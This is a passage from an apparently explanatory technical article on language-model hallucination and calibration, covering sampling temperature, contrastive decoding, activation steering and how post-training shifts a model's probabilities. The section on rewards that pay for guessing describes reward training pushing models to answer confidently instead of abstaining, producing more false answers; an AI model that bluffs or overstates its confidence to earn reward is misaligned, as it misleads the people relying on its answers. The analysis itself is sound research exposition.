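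Some of the 40% reduction in hallucination may come from the model reciting the repeated biographies. When 5% of the examples appear ten times, they make up about a third of the training data in that stage. If the model then produced them a third of the time, always correctly, and was as unreliable as before on everything else, its hallucination rate would fall by about 30%. Miao and Kearns attribute the effect to a shift of probability towards statements the model has learned well, but warn that a model may become predisposed to state the repeated facts. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of an Anthropic model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

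They chose the repeated examples at random and expect repeating the monofacts specifically to work better. They also leave open whether repetition would harm skills that depend on general rules, such as arithmetic, and whether the results extend beyond structured biographies.

The article's introduction says that repetition significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight configurations, but the significance tests in the main text compare miscalibration before and after. They show that repetition changed the model's probabilities, but not that it reduced falsehoods. The article also introduces calibration as a match between confidence and the proportion of statements that are factual, but it calculates a different quantity, generative miscalibration.

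#### Estimating miscalibration without the true distribution

Outside an experiment like this one, nobody knows the true distribution of the text. Miao and Kearns therefore propose replacing the miscalibration term in the 2024 bound with

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{p}_{B}\,\|\,g_{B})}$$

where $\hat{p}_B$ is the share of training examples in each probability bin and $g_B$ is the model's share. In the bigram experiments this divergence followed the exact miscalibration closely.

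However, the new bound does not hold in general, because it fails for a model that only repeats its training data. Such a model matches the training shares exactly, so the divergence is zero and the bound implies a hallucination rate close to the monofact rate, yet the model never hallucinates. This happens because the model is tested on the same examples it was trained on. Taking $\hat{p}_B$ from examples that the model didn't train on would reveal the facts it is missing.

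### Lower temperature and truncated sampling

A program can also concentrate probability while it samples, leaving the model itself alone. Temperature, $T$, changes each token's probability from $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen level. Greedy decoding, the extreme case, always takes the most likely token.

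Suppose a model is asked many questions, each with four possible one-token answers, and gives those answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The model is calibrated, so its most probable answer is correct on half the questions, its second most probable on a quarter, and so on. Suppose also that writers always give the correct answer.

| Sampling method | Probabilities | False answers | Generative miscalibration | Log loss (bits) |
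|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 65.5% | 0 | 1.743 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.53, 0.24, 0.14, 0.09 | 64.5% | 0.03 | 1.746 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.72, 0.18, 0.07, 0.03 | 58.0% | 0.22 | 1.950 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 0.56, 0.28, 0.17, 0 | 62.8% | 0.10 | infinite |
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 50.0% | 0.50 | infinite |

Every row below the first has fewer false answers and worse calibration. At temperature 0.5, the model gives its first choice a probability of 72%, but that choice is still correct only half the time. The model is now overconfident about the truth, and its probabilities also match the text poorly. An auditor can avoid the overconfidence about the truth by reading the model's confidence before the temperature is applied. Greedy decoding gives the lowest false-answer rate possible for a model with this much information that has to answer.

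Lowering the temperature can also increase the rate of false answers. If the program applies a temperature of 0.5 to each token in the birthday example, the calibrated predictor's chance of starting with "She was born on" rises from 90% to 98.8%. The dates that could follow remain equally likely, so the false-answer rate rises from 90% to about 98.5%.

#### What experiments with temperature found

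*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell with rising temperature in every model and dataset tested, and that small models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But each model was tested only on questions it had already answered correctly, so raising the temperature could only add errors.

Results for whole sets of questions are weaker. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of zero (effectively greedy decoding) gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. The median difference between the best and worst temperature was only about two percentage points for documents of 32,000 tokens, whereas the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. The answers were in the documents, so these results may not carry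 over to facts a model has to recall.

Lowering the temperature can't correct an error to which the model assigns a high probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled answers to questions that two models had confidently answered wrong. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the new answers repeated the same error. At 0.7, the figures were 68% for a Mistral model and 72% for a Qwen model, and fewer than 7.1% of the new answers were correct. At 1, the models repeated the error less often, but their text was incoherent and no more accurate.

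Concentrating probability also makes text duller. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, reports that methods that search for the most probable text produced repetitive loops. At the other extreme, sampling from the full distribution produced an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird.

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) restricts sampling most where randomness is assumed to do the most harm, which is late in a sentence, when few words can still make it true. The nucleus shrinks as each sentence goes on, down to a fixed minimum. At the same level of factuality, this gave more variety and less repetition than ordinary nucleus sampling. Greedy decoding isn't always the most accurate method either. In some tests, *REAL Sampling* (2024), which uses a small second model to help choose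 tokens, was slightly more factual.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding is supposed to be more selective. The program runs a model twice, once normally and once in a way that should make it hallucinate more, for example with noise added to an image it has to describe. If $z$ and $z^*$ are a token's scores in the two runs, before conversion to probabilities, the program uses

$$(1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha z^*$$

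which lowers the score of tokens that the second run favours. It usually also removes every token whose original probability is below some fraction, often a tenth, of the most likely token's.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction or the truncation does the work. They asked three models to describe 500 photographs and counted captions that mentioned an object not in the picture:

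| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Contrastive decoding with a noisy image | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Truncation without the contrast | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Truncation alone did better than truncation with the contrastive subtraction, and greedy decoding did best. The subtraction raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them. When Bendre and colleagues replaced it with random noise of a similar size, LLaVA's rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. The reported gains of these methods thus come mostly from truncation and share its usual drawback. A truncated model gives zero probability to the tokens it removes, so its log loss is infinite on any text that contains one.

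A text-only version called DoLa contrasts the predictions of a model's last layer and an earlier one. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract popular misconceptions. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 25.3% to 34.6%, but the much larger LLaMA-65B gained only 2.5 points. On another factual test, contrastive methods made Gemma-2-2B worse. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores come from ranking fixed answers by probability, without sampling, so the results for image captions don't directly explain them.

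### Entropy calibration

Truncation is common partly because text sampled from a base model tends to deteriorate as it gets longer. Cao and colleagues analyse this through entropy calibration. A model is entropy calibrated if its average log loss on text it generates itself, which is its entropy, equals its average log loss on text that people wrote:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat{p}}[-\log\hat{p}(y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log\hat{p}(y)]$$

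In the four-token example, the entropy and the log loss are both 1.74 bits at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the entropy drops to 1.19 bits and the log loss rises to 1.95 bits, so the output is too predictable. The definition doesn't depend on whether answers are true, so the model at temperature 1 meets it even though 65.5% of its answers are false.

Base models usually have the opposite problem. Cao and colleagues found that a model's entropy per token grows as it generates more text, while its log loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. They attribute this to the model occasionally producing a token that was rare in its training data, which then becomes part of the context and makes later predictions worse.

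#### Why larger models barely improve

Cao and colleagues estimate how often this happens with the same kind of count that gives the monofact rate. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{a}$. After training on $m$ tokens, the chance of generating one that appeared exactly once in training shrinks in proportion to

$$m^{1/a-1}$$

For ordinary text, $a$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For a set of programming solutions, $a$ was 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33.

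They then measured entropy calibration error in four families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The error fell as models grew, with a scaling exponent of about −0.05 on two text datasets and −0.3 on code, roughly as predicted. At an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The link between token frequencies and improvement is still tentative because it rests on only three datasets.

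#### Is the cost avoidable?

Lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0.8 reduced the excess entropy but raised log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues treat this loss as a measure of diversity, because a model has low log loss only if it gives reasonable probability to most of what people write. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, had the same effects.

They prove that correcting the entropy doesn't have to raise log loss. Ordinary temperature looks only at the probability of the next token. Their method also takes account of how unpredictable the text would be after that token:

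$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \;\propto\; \hat{p}(y_t)^{1+\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha H(y_t)}$$

where $H(y_t)$ is the entropy of everything that would follow $y_t$. The procedure works backwards from the end of the text and chooses the $\alpha$ at each position that minimises log loss. Since $\alpha = 0$ leaves the model unchanged, the loss can't end up higher than it started. The proof assumes that another model can predict the future entropy accurately, and the procedure would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, which is impractical.

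In the birthday example, "She was born on" can be followed by 365 equally likely dates, while "I don't know" ends the answer. With $\alpha = 1$, the adjustment raises the probability of "I don't know" from 10% to 82% and lowers the false-answer rate to 18%. An ordinary temperature of 0.5 also squares the probabilities, but it lowers the probability of "I don't know" to 1.2%.

But the theorem gives no reason to choose $\alpha = 1$ here. The calibrated predictor's entropy and log loss are already equal, at 5.63 nats, so the procedure would set $\alpha = 0$ and leave the false answers at 90%. Choosing $\alpha = 1$ would raise the log loss to 6.87 nats. In theory, correcting excess randomness can leave likelihood no worse, but withholding dates that the model doesn't know still lowers it, as the monofact bound requires.

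### Steering towards truthful answers

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the vectors that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers look for a direction in these vectors that separates, say, true answers from false ones, and add a multiple of it to the activations at every step.

An influential early version is by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked with LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, where the model often repeats misconceptions that are common in writing. They found that a simple classifier reading the activations could tell true answers from false ones far more often than the model gave true answers. The method has three steps:

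- Train a classifier on each attention head, one of the many components that carry information between positions in the text. The best head separated true from false answers 83.3% of the time.
- Select the heads with the most accurate classifiers and find each one's truthful direction, $\theta$, from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones.
- While the model generates, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to each selected head's output, where $\sigma$ is the usual spread of activations in that direction and $\alpha$ is the strength.

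Li and colleagues measured the side effects on ordinary web text, using cross-entropy and the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering. Their results for LLaMA-7B, in order of increasing divergence, include:

| Intervention | Strength $\alpha$ | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 | 0 |
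| Random direction | 20 | 32.3% | 31.2% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| All heads | 5 | 37.1% | 35.4% | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Individually selected activations | 15 | 55.3% | 39.2% | 4.01 | 1.95 |

The fourth column multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, because a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by always replying "I have no comment". As the strength increases, the model gives that reply more often, and the combined score rises and then falls. The last row has the highest rate of truthful answers, but the combined score has dropped and the loss has nearly doubled. If the losses are in nats, perplexity is more than six times its original value.

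Steering increased both truthfulness and cross-entropy more in a chat model. Vicuna, a fine-tuned LLaMA, gave truthful answers 55.6% of the time without steering and 88.6% with it. Its cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which about doubles perplexity.

Li and colleagues also report an exception. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on true and false answers while continuing to train it on web text, and truthfulness rose from 31.6% to 47.1% with a slightly lower cross-entropy, 2.10. Without the web text, cross-entropy rose drastically. A model can therefore become more truthful on one kind of question without becoming measurably worse at predicting general text. As with the birthday question, though, a large change on a few questions would hardly affect an average over web text.

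#### Why a little steering is cheap

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain how the cost grows. In their simplified model, steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales, where $M(z)$ measures how strongly the steering direction favours that token. If the original probabilities match the text, the average loss in a given context rises by

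$$\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\alpha M}\bigr] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[M] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\text{Var}(M)$$

The increase in loss has no linear term in the strength $\alpha$ because a trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where small changes in any direction make almost no difference. Halving $\alpha$ therefore cuts the increase to about a quarter.

The same formula covers temperature, with $M = \log p$ and $\alpha = 1/T - 1$. In the four-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 removed one percentage point of false answers, with a loss of 0.003 bits. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 removed 7.5 points, with a loss of 0.21 bits, so the loss was about 70 times as large while the reduction in false answers was only 7.5 times as large.

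Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the prediction on eleven language models and a million tokens of web text. In all eleven, the loss rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. It levelled off at very high strengths, where the steering direction dominates and the output no longer depends on the prompt. They steered towards concepts such as joy and evil, so their results don't show how much steering can improve truthfulness.

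Figures from *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) fit the pattern. Steering a model away from fabrication gave these perplexities on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Source of the steering direction | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication, end of the prompt | 5.23 | 7.28 | 13.85 |
| Spontaneous fabrication, end of the prompt | 5.46 | 8.11 | 14.64 |
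| Instructed fabrication, response | 7.99 | 48.17 | 276 |
| Spontaneous fabrication, response | 7.62 | 44.13 | 401 |

In the first two rows, cross-entropy (the log of perplexity) grows roughly with the square of the steering strength. The directions taken from the response raised perplexity far more but steered less effectively, so a large increase in perplexity does not indicate a large benefit. Random directions left perplexity almost unchanged.

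*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) refines Li and colleagues' method by replacing the simple classifiers with more flexible ones. The refined method beat the original on three general question sets, but its cross-entropy was about 10% higher.

#### Two kinds of perplexity

Some steering studies report the perplexity of the steered model's own output instead of its loss on human text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scores the steered responses using the original model, prompted to behave well. For most of the methods tested, the responses' cross-entropy was lowest near the best steering strength, though with one method for honesty it rose at high strengths. A low value means that the original model gives the responses high probability, but not that the steered model still gives reasonable probability to everything people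 write.

Very low perplexity can be a warning sign. *CircuitSteer* (2026) rejects any setting whose normalised perplexity is above 1.5, because the text is incoherent, or close to zero, because the text has collapsed into repetition. It also requires a minimum effect on behaviour. Under these criteria, Li and colleagues' method had no usable steering strength in three of eight combinations of model and task. The tasks included flattery and emotion, so this too is evidence about the side effects of steering, not its effect on hallucination.

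#### Known facts and unknown facts

Steering can only bring out answers that the model has already learned. *HACK* (2025) separates hallucinations on questions where the model has the relevant knowledge from those where it lacks it. On two sets of trivia and search questions, steering reduced the first kind but not the second. It also made the model wrong on up to 7% of the questions it had been answering correctly. The monofact bound concerns the second kind, so a large gain on TruthfulQA, where the truth is usually well documented, is weak evidence that steering would reduce errors about obscure birthdays.

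Steering can also improve calibration when it is measured against the truth. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) finds a direction associated with overconfidence when a model states how sure it is, and steers against it. Across six combinations of model and question set, both the expected calibration error and the Brier score of the stated confidence improved as steering strength increased, but in most of them the best results came at a moderate strength, beyond which calibration stopped improving or got worse.

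## What post-training does to a model's probabilities

Post-training changes the model itself, whereas steering and truncated sampling change the output of a finished model. The objective in the reinforcement-learning stage of post-training has no term for matching human text, but it usually has one for staying close to the starting model. That term lets us calculate how much calibration we should expect the model to lose in reaching a given reward.

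### The formula for reward training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually begin by training a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the score alone is a bad objective. The best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, $\pi_0$, and maximise

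$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability of response $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. We can treat $\pi_0$ as the base model, although in practice it has usually already had some supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses).

To find the best $\pi$, define

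$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model therefore gives each response its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for agents, with a sequence of steps in place of a single response.

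If one response earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so a calibrated model stays calibrated where all responses earn the same reward and generally loses calibration elsewhere.

### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers to a type of question. Across many such questions, the first answer is right 60% of the time and the second 40%, and the model can't tell from a question which one is right. Suppose also that the people who wrote the training text always gave the right answer. The model is then calibrated against both the text and the truth, because its probabilities match how often each answer appears and how often it is right.

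Now a developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since the model can't distinguish the cases, training depends on the average reward, which is 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds on the first answer rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{0.2/0.2} = 4.08$, a probability of 0.80.

| | Probability of the first answer | Wrong answers | Confidence minus accuracy | Log loss on human text (bits) |
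|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 48% | 0 | 0.97 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.80 | 44% | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.99 | 40% | 0.39 | 2.56 |

The model now makes fewer errors because it picks the better-supported answer more often. Its error rate can't fall below 40%, since that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.05 removes about four more percentage points of error but almost doubles the gap between confidence and accuracy. In this example, that gap equals the generative miscalibration, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the text.

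On this question, reward training with $\beta = 0.2$ has the same effect as lowering the base model's sampling temperature to 0.29.

### When the reward pays for guessing

In that example the model lost calibration but at least made fewer errors. Adding the option to abstain can make both worse.

Suppose the base model says "I don't know" to obscure questions half the time, as writers do, and is right on 30% of the questions it answers. The reward is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The average reward is then 0.3 for an attempt and 0 for an abstention, so with $\beta = 0.2$ training raises the odds of an attempt by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. The trained model attempts 82% of the questions. Right answers rise from 15% to 25% of all responses, and false ones rise from 35% to 57%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the model almost never abstains, and 70% of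 its responses are false.

The model also matches the text less closely than before, because it abstains on 18% of the questions and writers abstain on 50%. A developer who tracked only the number of right answers would see steady progress. Kalai and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats that guessing is always the better policy if an abstention scores no better than an error.

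Rewards based on human preferences can have a similar bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored differently worded answers with a public OpenAssistant reward model. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Training on those scores with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a hedged one by about 360, whether or not the hedge was justified.

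*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, regardless of the quality of the response. It also found that models' stated confidence was more inflated after RLHF than before it.

### The measurements that started the discussion

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, July 2022) reports tests of Anthropic's base models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model questions with lettered options and measured the probability it gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with the number of worked examples in the prompt.

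But the result depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they call a quick experiment on models after RLHF. The models looked badly miscalibrated. The researchers did not find this surprising, because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests, but they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature could not fix.

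OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and made the issue widely known. They cover part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it, so the average gap grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The bins include all four options for each question, even low-probability ones, so these figures aren't comparable with an ECE calculated only on a model's chosen answers.

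In 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still cites OpenAI's work as evidence that post-training harms calibration, but OpenAI's charts support less than people often conclude from them.

The charts cover only multiple-choice questions, which supply the possible answers and give no credit for abstaining, so they don't show what happens when a model writes its own answer or can decline to give one. They also can't separate the effects of the many changes OpenAI made in post-training, which included human feedback, additional reward models that checked responses against written rules, and a new conversational format.

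The charts also don't link calibration to hallucination. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF and improved greatly after it. So the same training made the model less calibrated on one test and more truthful on another. Nobody varied one while holding the other fixed, and we can't tell from a single model whether the loss of calibration contributed to the gain in truthfulness or only accompanied it.

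### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest comparison of base and post-trained models on open questions. They tested their prediction that base models are semantically calibrated when they answer directly, but that models that reason first or have been post-trained are not necessarily so.

The researchers tested base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and ran more than 650 evaluations.

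Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Neither size nor accuracy made a visible difference. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on the maths problems, including base models. Base models looked underconfident on the easier set because the most common of their 50 answers was almost always right but often only modestly more common than the others. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the easier problems, but they were overconfident on the harder ones. Post-training is therefore not the only cause of miscalibration, and it does not always cause overconfidence.

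These results don't cover every kind of question, because the theory behind them assumes that correct answers resemble what the training text says. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions that much of the training text repeats.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. Pooling answers across rewordings barely improved the base model's calibration, since it was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat model's answers varied more with the wording. A confidence measured on one phrasing of a question may therefore be less informative for a post-trained model than for a base model.

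### Supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

Post-training covers methods with different objectives. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does, but on a smaller set of chosen responses, so it should calibrate the model to those responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Each training example has a preferred response and a rejected one, and the method increases the probability of the first relative to the second, compared with the starting model. If the starting model's odds between two responses change by a factor $R$, DPO treats

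$$\frac{R^{\beta}}{1 + R^{\beta}}$$

as the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first, and it minimises the log loss of that prediction.

In the two-answer example, raters who know the truth prefer the first answer 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when $R^\beta = 1.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $R$ is about 58, and the probability of the first answer rises from 0.60 to 0.99. The model does learn a calibrated estimate of 60%, but this is the chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and we can recover it only by comparing the model's probabilities with those it had before post-training.

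Nakkiran and colleagues checked this contrast on three public models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. In their abstract, they write that reinforcement learning systematically breaks calibration, but this comparison tests DPO, and in the article itself they write only that post-training can break it.

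In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. For classification tasks, they took the model's confidence from its probabilities for the labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The table shows averages over seven tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

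| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but in the table both lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The starting model had already been through GRPO at its developer, so the experiment shows that more reinforcement learning didn't repair the calibration, not what reinforcement learning does to a calibrated model. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. Higher accuracy explains most of the change for GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but only about two-thirds of it for DPO.

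The good result for supervised fine-tuning also needs careful interpretation, because the training data included examples of judging answers to the same seven tasks. The model had therefore practised the skill that the test measured.

Xie and colleagues also found that a post-trained model's confidence can be extreme. On TriviaQA, the starting model gave 25% of its answers a confidence below 0.1 and about 69% a confidence above 0.9, leaving fewer than 6% in between. After supervised fine-tuning, 82% were in between. Their program uses confidence to decide when to search for more information, so with the starting model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed how often it searched.

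Post-trained models differ in how well calibrated they are. In the same study, GLM-4-9B, another public chat model, had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.037 on three of the four classification tasks with no extra training, but 0.315 on TriviaQA.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always help either. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), whether it helped depended on how confidence was calculated. The paper tested several confidence scores before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that is 0 when a score ranks answers no better than chance and 1 when it ranks them perfectly. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the measure rose from 0.06 to 0.35 for average token probability but fell from 0.09 to −0.24 for another score, which then tended to rank worse answers higher.

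### Rescaling the probabilities

If post-training only exaggerates a model's confidence, a developer can reduce it with temperature scaling. The developer finds the single temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's top answer and its accuracy stay the same.

In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.2$, a temperature of 3.47 turns the post-trained 0.80 back into exactly 0.60. If the example also included easier questions, on which the base model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, reward training would raise that probability to 0.998, and the same temperature would lower it to 0.86, below the original 0.90. A single temperature therefore corrects most of the miscalibration but not all of it, because reward training sharpens the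 probabilities by different amounts on the two kinds of question. In the DPO version of the example, a single temperature of 11 would restore the original probabilities exactly on every question.

In real models too, recalibration removes much of the error but not all of it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that temperature scaling cut the ECE on medical exam questions from 21.8% to 4.1%. Temperature scaling requires labelled answers, and the paper proposes using the base model's confidence as a guide where there are none. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places. The method improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier ones on three benchmarks.

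Temperature scaling adds no knowledge about individual questions. If it turns a post-trained model's poor confidence estimates into accurate ones, the model must already have been ranking its answers sensibly, which suggests that post-training preserved that information.

The information can disappear if the probabilities become too extreme. With $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of the favourite answer on a 90% question ends up within about one part in 80 million of 1, and on a 99% question it is closer still. Rounded to seven decimal places, both become exactly 1, and no rescaling can then tell them apart. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that on MMLU, GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1 on 45.7% of questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%, though the tendency varied strongly between model families. After recalibration, the average ECE was still below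 5% on most benchmarks. A method can achieve this by assigning all the tied answers their average accuracy, but that doesn't help identify which of them are wrong.

Rescaling corrects only the model's confidence in its answers. A developer can sample from the post-trained model as usual and apply the temperature only to the reported confidence. The two-answer model with $\beta = 0.2$ would then still be wrong 44% of the time instead of 48%, and its reported confidence in the more probable answer would be an accurate 60%. Its output would still differ from human text as much as before. Sampling at the higher temperature would make the output match human text again, but would also raise the error rate again.

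### Asking for a stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model for its confidence. Tian and colleagues compared the confidence that chat models stated with confidence estimated from ten sampled responses, and tried temperature scaling on both. The results below are for GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. To state their confidence, the models listed four guesses with a probability for each. The last two columns give the average accuracy as a system answers more of the questions, starting with those where its confidence is highest.

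| Model and questions | ECE, sampled | ECE, sampled and rescaled | ECE, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.959 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.334 | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.619 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.865 | 0.816 |
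| Llama-2-70B-Chat, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.361 | 0.231 | 0.407 | 0.465 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in every row, often by half or more. Rescaling the sampled confidence helped much less. One likely reason is that when all ten responses agree, the confidence is 100% and stays there at any temperature.

Selective accuracy improved less consistently than ECE. On TriviaQA and SciQ, Llama's stated confidence was a worse guide than its sampled confidence to which questions it would get right, despite the lower ECE. For GPT-4, the two were about equal on those datasets. Stated confidence was clearly the better guide for both models only on TruthfulQA. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from the models reporting lower confidence, without getting better at identifying which answers were wrong.

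Later tests of listing several guesses found smaller benefits. *REHEARSE* (2025) tried the method with Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, it lowered the ECE only from 0.199 to 0.174, left the Brier score unchanged, and reduced accuracy from 72.6% to 69.3%.

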